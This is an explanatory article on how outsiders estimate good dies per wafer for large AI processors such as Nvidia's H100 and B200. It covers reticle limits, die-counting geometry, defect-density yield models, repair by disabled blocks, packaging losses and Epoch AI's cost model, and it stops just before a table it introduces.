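# Yield of good dies per wafer for large AI chips

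## How many large dies fit on a wafer

The yield of good dies per wafer is the number of working chips a factory gets from one wafer, a disc of silicon. For the large processors that train and run AI models, it links a factory's wafer output to the number of chips that reach data centres. Neither TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of these processors, nor Nvidia, which designs the best-known ones, publishes the number. Outsiders estimate it using a formula that combines the size of the chip with an assumed rate of manufacturing faults.

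A wafer is a thin, round slice of very pure silicon, 300 mm across for advanced chips. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Grunewald and Phenicie explain in *How AI Chips Are Made* that the foundry processes the wafer as a whole, depositing, patterning and etching layer after layer in hundreds of steps. This repeats one circuit in a grid across the wafer, which a saw then cuts into rectangles called dies.

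Before a die becomes a product, it goes into a package that protects it and connects it to the rest of the system. In an AI chip, the package also holds stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which TSMC joins to the compute die by a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Nvidia's H100 has one compute die in its package and the newer B200 has two, so "chip" and "die" are not interchangeable after packaging.

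The number of good dies is the number of complete dies that fit on the wafer, called candidate dies, multiplied by the share of them that work. A speck of dust or a badly etched wire can stop a die from working, and a fault that does so is called a killing defect.

Yield is a trade secret, and neither the foundry nor its customer gains much by disclosing it. If a foundry published the yield of a customer's chip, rival foundries would learn how well its process runs, and the customer's competitors would learn roughly what the chip costs to make.

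Forecasters need the number of good dies per wafer to convert between chips and wafers. Epoch AI, for instance, estimates how many AI chips each company sold and then calculates how many wafers those chips used. Its *Methodology* lists yield among the assumptions in that step. Using this method, it found that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Estimating how many AI chips a new factory could supply requires the reverse calculation, in which a 10% error in good dies per wafer becomes a 10% error in chips.

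### The size of the dies

NVIDIA (2022) reports that the H100 die has an area of 814 mm², contains 80 billion transistors, and is made on TSMC's 4N process. A Twitter user, Locuza, independently measured the die in a photograph and got 822.88 mm². Killian, in *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured*, attributes the difference to the scribe lines, the narrow lanes between dies, which NVIDIA's figure excludes.

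Nvidia did not disclose the size of the B200's two dies at launch and described them only as "reticle-sized", from which AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* inferred that each was over 800 mm². TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), based on a teardown of a B200 taken from a server, called the dies "near-reticle sized". xpu.pub assumes 860 mm², presumably rounded from the 858 mm² maximum that lithography machines can print. About 800 mm² per die is a reasonable working figure, though if it is wrong, the dies are probably larger.

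### The reticle limit

*NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced* lists the main dies of three successive Nvidia generations at 815, 826 and 814 mm². The sizes are similar because all three are just under the largest die that the lithography machine can print.

That machine is a lithography scanner. It shines light through a photomask, a kind of stencil carrying the circuit pattern, and shrinks the image fourfold onto the wafer, printing one rectangle at a time. According to SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum*, the standard mask pattern measures 104 by 132 mm, so the printed field is 26 by 33 mm. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, the product page for a scanner that makes chips of this class, lists the same maximum. The maximum area is therefore 858 mm², which engineers call the reticle limit because "reticle" is another word for the mask.

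A die must fit within both dimensions of the exposure field, 26 mm by 33 mm, although people usually quote the limit as an area. A square die with the H100's area of 814 mm² would be 28.5 mm wide, so entering a square H100 into a die-per-wafer calculator models a chip that nobody could print in one exposure. The real die must measure between about 24.7 mm by 33 mm and 26 mm by 31.3 mm, so its area nearly determines its shape.

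An H100 die fills 95% of the exposure field, so each exposure prints one die. Smaller dies can share a field, and how well they share it affects the cost of the wafer. In a deliberately awkward example, SemiAnalysis compares a product built from one 25 by 32 mm die with one built from two smaller dies (chiplets) of 13.5 by 32 mm each. At the same defect density, a wafer yields 30 good large dies or 79 good chiplets, enough for 39 products. At $17,000 a wafer, the silicon for one product costs $567 with the large die and $430 with the chiplets.

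Two chiplets side by side are 27 mm wide, but the scanner's exposure field is only 26 mm wide, so each exposure can print only one chiplet. The scanner then needs 1.875 times as many exposures to cover the wafer, which SemiAnalysis estimates adds $2,174 per wafer in lithography costs. To keep a 50% margin, a foundry would then charge $21,364 per wafer. That raises the silicon cost of a pair of chiplets to $541 and reduces the saving from $136 to $26, not counting the cost of the more complicated packaging.

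A reader commenting on the article objects that no sensible designer would draw the chiplet that way. If it spanned the full 26 mm width of the field and about half its length, the reader argues, the scanner would lose closer to 10% of its throughput. The objection seems right in substance, but two 432 mm² chiplets laid out this way would take up 33.2 mm, slightly more than the length of the field, so the designer would have to trim each by about 1%. SemiAnalysis itself calls the example a worst case and expects most chiplet designs to use the field better than large dies do.

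The limit will probably not change for the chips discussed here. ASML's next generation of scanners, known as High-NA, prints finer detail but has a field of only 26 by 16.5 mm (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*). That is 429 mm², about half the area of an H100 die. TechSpot reported in September 2026 that TSMC expects to use High-NA in volume from 2030, and that ASML aims to have larger masks ready for production by 2033. Those masks would restore the bigger field.

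### Counting the candidates

The quickest estimate, wafer area divided by die area, is too high, and for large dies it is far too high. Rectangles cannot completely fill a circle, so the division also counts the area of partial dies around the rim. For a 300 mm wafer with an area of 70,686 mm² and a die of 814 mm², it gives 86 dies.

A standard formula subtracts an allowance for those fragments:

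candidate dies ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of the die. The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of the die. The second is the circumference of the wafer divided by the diagonal of a square die, which is roughly the number of dies that the wafer's edge cuts through. For the H100 the terms are 86.8 and 23.4, which leaves 63 dies. AnySilicon, which runs a popular online calculator based on a formula of this type, advises users to get the final count from the foundry.

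Foundries don't use the outer few millimetres of the wafer, called the edge exclusion, because layers come out uneven there and handling equipment touches it. The formula still counts this ring as usable. Excluding a 3 mm ring reduces the usable diameter to 294 mm, and the formula then gives 60 dies.

Placing an actual grid of dies on the wafer is more work but more reliable. The grid has to include the scribe lines, which are the lanes where the saw cuts and where foundries also put test structures. With a 0.1 mm lane, a die of 26 by 31.3 mm repeats every 26.1 mm across and every 31.4 mm down. If four dies meet at the centre of the wafer, the dies can be counted row by row. The number that fit in each row depends on the width of the circle at the row's outer edge, where it is narrowest. At y mm above or below the centre, the usable circle extends √(147² − y²) mm to either side.

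| Row, counting outwards from the centre | Distance of its outer edge from the centre (mm) | Usable width to either side (mm) | Whole dies to either side | Dies in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 31.4 | 143.6 | 5 | 10 |
| Second | 62.8 | 132.9 | 5 | 10 |
| Third | 94.2 | 112.9 | 4 | 8 |
| Fourth | 125.6 | 76.4 | 2 | 4 |

That makes 32 dies in the upper half of the wafer and 32 in the lower half, or 64 in all. A fifth row would end 157 mm from the centre, beyond the wafer's edge.

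The count depends on where the grid sits on the wafer. It is again 64 when the wafer's centre is at the midpoint of a die's short side, 62 when it is at the midpoint of a long side, and 67 when it is in the middle of a die. Ng, Tam and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Wafer Packing and New Results*, note that a regular grid allows only a limited set of placement schemes, so a foundry can search them and pick a good one. On that basis, 67 is a plausible figure for a competent foundry.

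I would not lean on it, because the 67 hangs by a thread.

The outermost corners in that layout lie 146.6 mm from the centre, less than 0.5 mm inside the usable circle. Widening the edge exclusion from 3 to 3.5 mm removes four dies, leaving 63. The same four are lost if the die is 25.9 mm wide and correspondingly longer, as it would have to be for both the die and the scribe line to fit inside the 26 mm field. The layout in the table has more than 2 mm to spare at every corner and keeps its 64 dies in both cases.

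The count averages about 63 over all possible positions of the grid. The simple formula also gave 63, but only because two errors happen to cancel. It ignores the edge exclusion, which makes the result too high, and it subtracts too much for the rim when dies are this large, which makes the result too low. Correcting only the first error lowers the result to 60. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) compares several such formulas with exact counts and provides adjusted coefficients for them.

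The shape of the die has only a modest effect on the count. At the other extreme, 24.7 by 33 mm, the same four positions give 58, 64, 64 and 65 dies. A square die, which can't be made at this size, averages 63, although a calculator that picks the best position will report 68. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) gives 72 H100-sized dies, more than any of these layouts.

An estimate of 64 candidate dies per wafer is therefore sound for the H100, to within about three dies, or 5%. The estimate is less certain for the B200 because its die size is unknown. A die of 25 by 32 mm, exactly 800 mm², averages 64 candidates over all positions of the grid, while one that filled the whole field would average 59. Each B200 needs two dies, so 64 candidates are enough for at most 32 packages, even with no defects.

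## Choosing a defect density and calculating the defect-free share

An H100 wafer has about 64 candidate dies, and killing defects spoil some of them. The defect-free yield is the share of dies without a killing defect. It depends on the die area (A) and the defect density (D), the average number of killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. Several formulas calculate the yield from A and D, based on different assumptions about how evenly defects are spread over the wafers.

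### Defects scattered at random

In the simplest case, each defect lands independently and is equally likely to land anywhere on the wafer. At D = 0.1, the wafer's 707 cm² contain about 71 killing defects. An H100 die covers 8.14 cm², or 1.15% of that area, so each defect has a 98.85% chance of missing it. The die works only if all 71 miss it, and the chance of that is 0.9885 to the power of 71, or about 44%.

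In general the probability is (1 − A/W)^(DW), where W is the area of the wafer. When the wafer is much larger than the die, this is very close to

Y = exp(−AD)

which engineers call the Poisson model. The product AD is the average number of killing defects per die, 0.814 for the H100 at this density. About 52 of the 71 defects fall on the 64 complete dies, but some dies take two or more, so 28 take none.

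In this model, the defect densities of the separate layers add up to the total defect density (Leachman, 2014, *Yield Modeling and Analysis*). If one layer contributes 0.02 of a total of 0.1, halving the defects in that layer raises the H100's yield from 44% to 48%.

### Why clustering helps large dies

Real defects cluster. A scratch damages neighbouring dies, a dirty machine sheds particles onto one batch of wafers, and films form poorly near the wafer's edge. Leachman notes that defect densities vary widely from chip to chip, wafer to wafer and batch to batch.

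At the same average density, more dies work when defects are bunched together, because more of the defects land on dies that are already ruined. Suppose half the wafers have no defects and the other half have 0.2 per cm². The average is 0.1 per cm², but the Poisson yields for H100 dies are 100% and 20%, so 60% of the dies work, compared with 44% if every wafer had 0.1 per cm². For a 1 cm² phone chip, the same bunching raises the yield only from 90.5% to 90.9%, because few dies that small would have had two defects anyway.

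### Averaging over a varying density

B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs turned this observation into a method. According to *Multilevel Clustering Fault Model for IC Manufacture*, Murphy had found by 1964 that the Poisson formula did not always predict yields adequately. The remedy was to treat the density itself as variable and average the Poisson result over it:

Y = ∫ f(x) exp(−Ax) dx

Here x is the local defect density, f(x) describes how common each value of x is, and D is the average of x. Each model below comes from this integral with a different choice of f.

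A bell curve would be a natural choice, but MIT OpenCourseWare's *Yield Modeling* (2008) notes that the integral then has no closed form. Murphy used a triangle instead, rising from zero to a peak at D and falling back to zero at 2D. Adding two independent quantities, each spread evenly between 0 and D, produces exactly this triangle, which is why the **Murphy model** is a square:

Y = [(1 − exp(−AD)) / (AD)]²

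R. A. Seeds proposed an exponential distribution, in which most of the silicon is fairly clean and a small part is very dirty. This is much stronger clustering than Murphy's, and the **Seeds model** is correspondingly more generous:

Y = 1 / (1 + AD)

The name "Seeds model" is used for two different formulas. The reference page *Test Yield Models* gives it as exp(−√(AD)), but includes a correction from a reader, Kimo Cummings, who attributes that formula to Gordon Moore. Moore presented it around 1970 as a fit to data. For the H100 at D = 0.1, Moore's formula gives 41% and Seeds's gives 55%, so anyone who picks "Seeds" from a calculator's menu should check which formula it uses.

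The **negative binomial model** makes the amount of clustering adjustable. It uses a gamma distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on a clustering parameter, α:

Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

Okabe and colleagues proposed the negative binomial formula, and Charles Stapper popularised it. A low α means that defects are strongly clustered. The formula is identical to Seeds's at α = 1, close to Murphy's around 5, and nearly Poisson above about 10. A foundry can estimate α from its own wafers as μ²/(σ² − μ), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the number of defects per die. MIT OpenCourseWare gives 1.5 to 2 as typical for memory chips and microprocessors. That range predates the H100's process by more than a decade, so α = 2 is more a conventional choice than a measured value.

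The **Bose-Einstein model** looks similar but needs a different input. It applies Seeds's formula separately to each critical layer, meaning a layer difficult enough to cause many of the fatal defects, and multiplies the results:

Y = 1 / (1 + Ad)^n

Here n is the number of critical layers and d is the defect density of one layer. Cummings traces the idea to Seeds, who suggested n = 3 at a time when chips typically had three such layers.

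The Bose-Einstein formula uses a defect density per critical layer, which *Yield Models* distinguishes from the D in the other formulas. Suppose a process has ten critical layers with 0.01 defects per cm² in each, or 0.1 in total. The Bose-Einstein formula then gives the H100 a yield of 46%. Mistakenly entering the total in that formula gives 0.3%, while entering the per-layer density in the Poisson formula gives 92%. A published Bose-Einstein density can therefore be used only if n, the number of critical layers, is also known.

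### The H100 at three defect densities

Each cell gives the defect-free yield of an 8.14 cm² die and, in brackets, the number of defect-free dies out of 64 candidates.

| Model | D = 0.05 per cm² | D = 0.1 per cm² | D = 0.2 per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 67% (43) | 44% (28) | 20% (13) |
| Murphy | 67% (43) | 47% (30) | 24% (16) |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 69% (44) | 51% (32) | 30% (19) |
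| Seeds | 71% (45) | 55% (35) | 38% (24) |

The choice of model makes little difference at low defect density. At D = 0.05, switching from Poisson to Seeds adds fewer than three good H100 dies per wafer, whereas doubling D to 0.1 removes 10 to 14. Clustering raises yield by putting more of the defects on dies that already have one, which leaves more dies defect-free. Under the Poisson model, only 6% of H100 dies have two or more defects at D = 0.05, so clustering can change the yield only slightly. At D = 0.2 the share is 48%, and the gap between the models grows to 12 dies, about the same as the effect of a factor-of-two error in D.

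Beyond that point, the estimated yield depends mostly on the choice of model. GlobalSino's *Electron microscopy* tabulates yields at an average of ten defects per die: 0.0% for Poisson, 1.0% for Murphy, 2.8% for the negative binomial with α = 2, and 9.1% for Seeds.

For large dies, Leachman considers the negative binomial model potentially the most accurate if there are data to set α, and notes that engineers often use Murphy's model when there are none. The Poisson model has a good record on dies of up to 0.25 cm², but an H100 is more than thirty times that size. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) also uses the negative binomial, because it accounts for defect clustering. At D = 0.1, the negative binomial gives only two more good dies per wafer than Murphy, so the choice of model matters less than the choice of D.

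### What TSMC has disclosed

The H100's 4N process belongs to TSMC's 5 nm family, for which the most useful public figures are from 2020. In *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, Cutress (2020) read a density of 0.10 to 0.11 defects per cm² for the 5 nm process from a graph TSMC showed at its technology symposium. TSMC expected to get below 0.10 in the following quarter. Its older 7 nm process had reached 0.09 three quarters after volume production began. These are the closest published figures for the H100, but they are dated, as they describe a process whose first products were phone chips, two years before the H100.

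TSMC's next comparison, in April 2025, set the defect density of its 2 nm process against that of its 3, 5 and 7 nm processes at the same stage of development. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* gives no absolute values. It reports that 2 nm was below all its predecessors, but also describes a 2 nm curve that starts above the 5 nm one. TweakTown's *TSMC's new 2nm node progressing smoothly* has 2 nm level with 5 nm. Measuring the chart in Tom's Hardware can't settle the matter, because an AI image generator redrew it. TSMC's chart is evidence that 2 nm was maturing about as well as earlier processes, but it can't supply a value of D.

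In a presentation summarised in *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* (Nenni, 2026), TSMC said that yield and defect density have improved consistently, even for complex designs with dies over 500 mm². This is encouraging for AI chips, as is TSMC's experience with such large dies, shipments of which rose sixfold between 2022 and 2026. But Nenni gives no values for yield or defect density, and no 2026 values for the 4 nm or 3 nm processes appear to be public.

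The range of plausible defect densities is wider for 3 nm. The first version was hard to produce at good yield, according to SemiAnalysis, and used about 25 layers of extreme ultraviolet lithography, almost twice as many as 5 nm. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for products built from several smaller dies, assumes 0.005 defects per mm² (0.5 per cm²) for 3 nm. At that density, the negative binomial model with α = 2 gives an H100-sized die a yield of 11%, or seven good dies per wafer. The assumed density looks high for a mature process, since the two previous generations reached about 0.1 per cm².

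Some forecasters skip D and assume a yield directly. Epoch AI puts the yield of logic dies at 50 to 85%, with larger dies yielding less. If the bottom of that range applies to a die the size of the H100, it implies a D of 0.085 under Poisson, 0.10 under the negative binomial and 0.12 under Seeds, all close to TSMC's figure from 2020. Epoch AI counts dies that pass testing, which makes this agreement less certain. If these include dies with faulty parts switched off, the implied defect density is higher.

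### Why a small chip is a poor guide

Before a process enters volume production, the only public evidence of its defect density is usually the yield of a test chip, and estimating D from that yield can take a lot of guesswork. In *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, Cutress (2019) started from an average yield of 80%, which TSMC had reported without giving the chip's size. Cutress estimated an area of 17.92 mm² from the amount of memory on the chip and used an online calculator to get a D of 1.27 per cm². But TSMC's paper was ambiguous about which test chip the yield described. If the yield was for the memory alone, which covered 5.4 mm², D would be 4.26 per cm².

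Eight months later, TSMC's own graph showed 0.10 to 0.11, about a twelfth of the lower estimate. Part of the difference must be real improvement, and the rest is probably because the test chip had no circuitry for repairing itself. At a defect density of 1.27, an H100-sized die would have about ten defects on average and, under the Poisson model, there would be no working dies.

On a mature process, small chips have the opposite weakness, because their yield barely changes with defect density. A chip of 18 mm² has a Poisson yield of 98.2% at D = 0.1 and 96.5% at D = 0.2. If an unrelated fault ruined another 1.7% of the chips, an analyst would conclude that D had doubled and would cut the H100 estimate from 28 dies to 13.

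TSMC still reports early progress this way. In July 2026 it announced a yield of close to 90% on a 256-megabit memory test chip for A14, a process due in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* cautions that such a figure does not directly represent a commercial processor's yield.

A phone chip of about 100 mm² is a better guide, though the D inferred from it can still be too high or too low. Some losses do not depend on die size. If defects at D = 0.1 and a fixed loss of 5% together reduce the phone chip's yield to 86%, an analyst who attributes the whole loss to defects will infer a D of 0.15. The Poisson model then predicts a yield of 29% for the H100, but the true yield with the same fixed loss would be 42%.

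Losses at the wafer's edge have the opposite effect, because a larger share of large dies sits there. In the 64-die layout worked out earlier, 24 dies, or three in eight, are on the outside of the grid, compared with about one in eight for a 100 mm² chip. In a survey of chip factories that Leachman conducted with Neil Berglund in 2002 and 2003, edge losses were the dominant systematic problem, and whole-wafer yields were 85% to 99% of those in the middle. In the same survey, patterns sometimes went missing from an exposure when the wafer's surface was not level with the lens, particularly on large dies. An H100 die fills nearly the whole exposure field, so it always includes the worst part of the field, while a phone chip can lie outside it.

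D also depends on the chip's layout when the formula uses the full area of the die. A defect ruins a die only if it lands where it can break a wire or join two wires together, and engineers call the total area of such places the critical area. Densely packed circuits have more critical area, so two designs made on the same production line can have different values of D.

TSMC can avoid part of this problem because it knows which dies failed on each wafer. Leachman describes windowing, in which engineers treat each group of neighbouring dies as one large die that works only if every die in the group works. For example, eight adjacent phone chips of 1 cm² cover nearly the area of an H100. The share of such groups with no failures estimates the yield of a die that size and accounts for how defects actually cluster. Outsiders don't have the wafer maps, and the yield of a phone chip alone gives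 them almost no information about α.

### How D falls as a process matures

Defect density is highest when a process is new and falls as engineers find the causes of failures. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC attributes the speed of this learning to production volume and the variety of products made, since both expose problems sooner. Simplifying the process also lowers defect density. Cutress suggests that 5 nm benefited from extreme ultraviolet lithography, which replaced about four older patterning steps with one, leaving fewer chances for a defect.

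Leachman's survey measured how fast yield losses fell on much older processes. The average decline was 4.4% a month at 350 nm, 4.0% at 250 nm and 6.5% at 180 nm, so losses halved in 10 to 17 months. The slowest factory cut losses by 1.5% a month and the fastest by 12%. Even on mature processes, the factories seemed unable to get losses on a 0.5 cm² chip below 10%. TSMC's 5 nm process was already better than that in 2020, when a defect density of 0.1 would have caused losses of about 5% on a chip of that size.

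The 5 nm family had two more years of production before the H100 and several more since, so a D of 0.05 is quite possible by now, but no disclosure confirms it, and the extra losses of a reticle-sized die could offset some of the gain. The sensible central value for the H100 is still 0.1, with 0.05 as the optimistic case; 0.2 better suits a process early in its life. The negative binomial model with α = 2 gives 32 defect-free dies per wafer at D = 0.1 and 44 at D = 0.05. The B200's dies are about 800 mm² each and use a process from the same family, so their defect-free yield is almost the same, at 51% for D = 0.1.

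## From defect-free dies to finished chips

Under the Poisson model, at a defect density of 0.1 per cm², 28 of the 64 H100 dies on a wafer have no killing defect. Nvidia can sell many of the other 36 because it designs its large chips to run with some parts switched off. A supply estimate therefore needs the usable yield, which is the share of candidate dies that Nvidia can sell after switching off the faulty parts.

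### Switching off faulty blocks

Most of the computing on an H100 happens in streaming multiprocessors (SMs), identical processing blocks that can work independently. According to NVIDIA, the full die has 144 SMs, arranged in 72 pairs across eight clusters. The main product, the H100 SXM, enables only 132, so a die with a defect in one SM can still be sold as an H100 SXM if the rest of it works. NVIDIA's SM counts always come in whole pairs, which suggests that it disables both SMs in a pair when one is faulty. If so, the die can tolerate defects in up to six pairs.

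Dies with more damage can be sold as a lesser product. The PCIe version of the H100 enables 114 SMs and can work with an entire cluster disabled. Intel did something similar in 2006, according to Cerebras, when it sold dual-core processors with one bad core as the single-core Core Solo. The H100 also has spare capacity outside its SMs, since it uses 50 of its 60 MB of cache and 10 of its 12 memory controllers. Whether that spare capacity saves many dies depends on how freely Nvidia can choose which parts to leave unused.

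The number of disabled SMs is a poor guide to the number of defects. An H100 die has 0.8 defects on average at D = 0.1, yet every H100 SXM has 12 disabled SMs. Most of those SMs must be working, and Nvidia disables them so that all H100s perform the same.

The B200's two dies have 160 SMs in total, the number NVIDIA gives for the later Blackwell Ultra. To find out which are enabled, Chen and Patel (2026), in *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell*, ran linked tasks that the hardware always places in the same cluster and recorded which SMs worked together. They then timed every SM as it read through data in the chip's cache. The SMs fell into two sets more than 300 clock cycles apart, which Chen and Patel took to be the two dies. One die had 39 of its 40 pairs of SMs enabled and the other had 35, making 148 SMs in all, though the makeup of the last cluster was partly a guess.

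An uneven split is useful to Nvidia. If each die had to have at least 37 of its 40 pairs working, a die with 35 would be scrap. If the allowance instead applies to the whole package, Nvidia can match that die with one that has fewer defects. But the measurements can't distinguish a faulty pair from a good one that Nvidia switched off, and Chen and Patel note that the pattern differs from chip to chip. The measurements therefore show that the B200 tolerates an uneven split, but not how often defects make one necessary.

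### What repair does to the yield

A simple model of repair needs one extra number. Suppose that a share r of the die's area is repairable, meaning that a defect there costs only a spare block. Only defects in the remaining area, A(1 − r), then kill the die, and the Poisson yield becomes

Y = exp(−AD(1 − r))

for as long as the spare blocks last. Each cell below gives the usable yield of an H100 die and, in brackets, the number of usable dies out of 64.

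| Repairable share of the die | D = 0.05 per cm² | D = 0.1 per cm² | D = 0.2 per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% (43) | 44% (28) | 20% (13) |
| r = 0.5 | 82% (52) | 67% (43) | 44% (28) |
| r = 0.7 | 89% (57) | 78% (50) | 61% (39) |

At D = 0.1, repair adds 15 to 22 usable dies per wafer, far more than changing the yield model did. It also makes the choice of model matter less. With r = 0.5, the negative binomial model with α = 2 gives 44 usable dies and the Poisson model gives 43, a difference of one die compared with four without repair.

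The condition about spare blocks matters little if defects fall at random. At D = 0.1 and r = 0.7, the repairable part of an H100 die has 0.57 defects on average, and the chance of seven or more, which is more than six spare pairs can cover, is about two in a million. Even at D = 0.2, the chance is about two in ten thousand. A scratch or a burst of particles could still cause too many defects for the spares, as Cerebras points out.

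The main weakness of this estimate is that r, the repairable fraction of the die, is an assumption, because Nvidia has not published the figure. Cerebras says that caches, memory controllers and on-chip wiring may take up as much as half of a processor like the H100, though designers can build redundancy into those parts too. If SMs fill the other half and only they can be repaired, r is 0.5. An r of 0.7 would require 40% of the non-SM area to be repairable as well.

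The formula contains D and r only as the product D(1 − r), so yield figures alone cannot determine r. For example, an H100 with D = 0.05 and no repair and one with D = 0.1 and r = 0.5 both give 43 good dies per wafer. An analyst who infers D from the share of dies sold and then applies a repair factor counts the repair twice.

Cerebras, a competitor of Nvidia, has a commercial interest in writing about defect tolerance because it has to persuade customers that its processor, which occupies most of a wafer, can be manufactured. The processor has 970,000 cores of about 0.05 mm² each. In Cerebras's comparison, at the equivalent of D = 0.1, a wafer of H100-sized dies has 59 defects and loses 361 mm² of silicon to them, while the Cerebras chip has 46 defects and loses 2.2 mm², about 164 times less.

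That ratio overstates Cerebras's advantage. It is based on 6.2 mm² per SM, the area of the entire H100 die divided by the 132 enabled SMs. At that size, the full set of 144 SMs would cover 893 mm², more than the die itself. If SMs take up half the die, each is about 2.8 mm², so a defect in one wastes less than half as much silicon as Cerebras calculates. Cerebras concedes that 6.2 mm² is probably too high.

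Smaller cores reduce the area lost to each defect, but that area is a poor measure of what each company gets from a wafer. Cerebras enables 93% of its cores and Nvidia enables 92% of the H100's SMs, so both give up a similar share of their processing blocks. Cerebras also acknowledges that even fault-tolerant chips do not yield close to 100% in practice. This is evidence against a very high r, especially since Cerebras would benefit from claiming the opposite.

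### Dies that work but miss their targets

Some dies pass every functional test but run too slowly or draw too much power. Small manufacturing variations can make transistors across a whole die slower or leakier than intended without causing a countable defect. The parametric yield is the share of working dies that meet the product's speed and power targets. Multiplying it by the functional yield gives the share of all dies that both work and meet those targets. *Brief Intel 18A Yield Note*, by Irrational Analysis, gives the example of a factory where 80% of the products work and half of those meet the specification, so only 40% can be sold as planned.

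The newsletter, whose author invests heavily in chip companies, uses the distinction to explain a rumour from late 2024. Intel had announced a defect density of 0.4 per cm² for its 18A process, but according to the rumour, one processor chiplet had a yield of only 10%. At that defect density, the Poisson yield of a 1 cm² die is 67%, so both figures could be true for a die of that size if only about 15% of the defect-free dies met their targets. The example shows how far the two kinds of yield can differ, but it is weak evidence about Intel, because a reader's comment traces the 10% to an anonymous source in *The New York Times* who may have been describing another company's test chip.

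A manufacturer can still sell slow dies at a lower clock speed. It can also disable the slowest or most power-hungry blocks, which might explain why the H100 has so many more spare SMs than random defects require. The H100's parametric yield is not public. If it were 95%, the 43 usable dies in the repair model with r = 0.5 would fall to 40.

### Blackwell's mask change

A design flaw can reduce yield even when the production line is running well. In August 2024, five months after Nvidia unveiled Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2024) disclosed that the company had changed the Blackwell GPU's mask "to improve production yield" and had written down the value of "low-yielding Blackwell material". Nvidia's gross margin fell from 78.4% to 75.1% in one quarter, a drop worth about $1 billion at that quarter's revenue. The company attributed the fall mainly to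 these write-downs and to a larger share of new products, but did not say how much each contributed.

In October 2024, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's Blackwell chip was functional but that a design flaw had made the yield low, and called it "100% Nvidia's fault" (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, 2024, *Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says*). By then Nvidia had fixed the flaw with TSMC's help.

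Neither Nvidia nor Huang said what the flaw was. Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, reported rumours that Nvidia had to redesign the small silicon bridges that connect the two dies, the top few metal layers of the dies, and the layout of the dies' contacts with the package. If the rumours are right, the flaw was largely where the die meets the package.

Whatever the cause, no one could have predicted this loss from a defect density. Because the B200's dies are so similar to the H100's in size and process, a forecaster in mid-2024 would have predicted about the same yield for both and been badly wrong about one of them.

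### Two dies in one package

A B200 works only if both of its dies do. At D = 0.1 and r = 0.5, a die of 800 mm² has a usable yield of 67%. If dies were paired without being tested first, both would be usable in only 45% of pairs (67% squared), and 64 candidate dies, or 32 pairs, would make only 14 chips.

In practice, chipmakers test dies on the wafer and package only those that pass, called known good dies. The same wafer has 43 usable dies, enough for 21 pairs. Squaring the yield would be right if TSMC packaged neighbouring dies without testing them, but it counts a good die as lost whenever its neighbour is bad, and here it understates output by a third.

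*Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* accounts for defective dies that pass testing. The chance that both dies in a two-die package are good is the square of the chance that a single die that passed is good. If 1% of the dies that pass are faulty, about 2% of two-die packages will contain at least one faulty die.

Packaging causes further losses. In *Chiplet Actuary*, Feng and Ma (2022) argue that multiplying the yields of each step works for a chip with one die but not for a package with several, so their model tracks which parts each failure destroys. In the "chip-last" assembly order they recommend, the manufacturer first makes the interposer, the layer that carries the wiring between dies. It then bonds the dies to the interposer, and the interposer to the base of the package. If the manufacturer finds a bad interposer before attaching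 any dies, no dies are wasted, but a failed bond later can waste everything already attached.

If each of n parts bonds to the interposer successfully with probability y, all of them do so with probability yⁿ. Packaging yield is this probability multiplied by the yield of the final bond, to the base. An H100 has six main parts to attach (one compute die and five HBM stacks), while a B200 has ten (two dies and eight stacks). If, for illustration, every bond including the final one had a yield of 99%, packaging yield would be 93% for the H100 and 90% for the B200. A package with more parts therefore has a lower yield, even with equally reliable bonds.

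The B200's bonds are also harder to make. Patel and colleagues describe the B200 as the first high-volume design to use CoWoS-L, which embeds silicon bridges in an organic interposer. The H100 uses the older CoWoS-S, whose interposer is a single slab of silicon. Silicon and organic material expand by different amounts when heated, which can warp the CoWoS-L package. TSMC also has to place the bridges between the two compute dies very precisely, because they carry 10 terabytes per second.

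A failed package is expensive because the good dies and memory inside it are lost too. Feng and Ma found the cost of these wasted dies significant enough to count separately. In their model of a 900 mm² system on a 7 nm process with a silicon interposer, packaging accounts for about half the total cost when these losses are included.

### Testing Epoch AI's cost model for the B200

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates the chip's cost with a model that includes both kinds of yield. The model assumes a wafer cost of $17,000, a die yield between 40 and 70% (most likely 60%), and a packaging yield between 65 and 95%. It draws values from these ranges many times and averages the results. The total includes about $900 for the two compute dies, $2,900 for memory, $1,100 for packaging and $1,000 for parts lost in failed packages, with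 the remainder going to other components.

The model's $900 for two dies works out to $450 each. Dividing the $17,000 wafer cost by $450 gives about 38 good dies per wafer, or 19 pairs. Because Epoch AI rounded the $900, the true figure could be anywhere from 36 to 40. A 60% yield on 64 candidate dies also gives about 38, so the model must be based on close to 64 candidates per wafer.

Whether 60% is a good estimate depends on what it measures, which Epoch AI does not specify in the cost model. The table gives the defect density each die yield implies for an 800 mm² die under the Poisson model, first if the yield counts only defect-free dies and then if it counts all usable ones.

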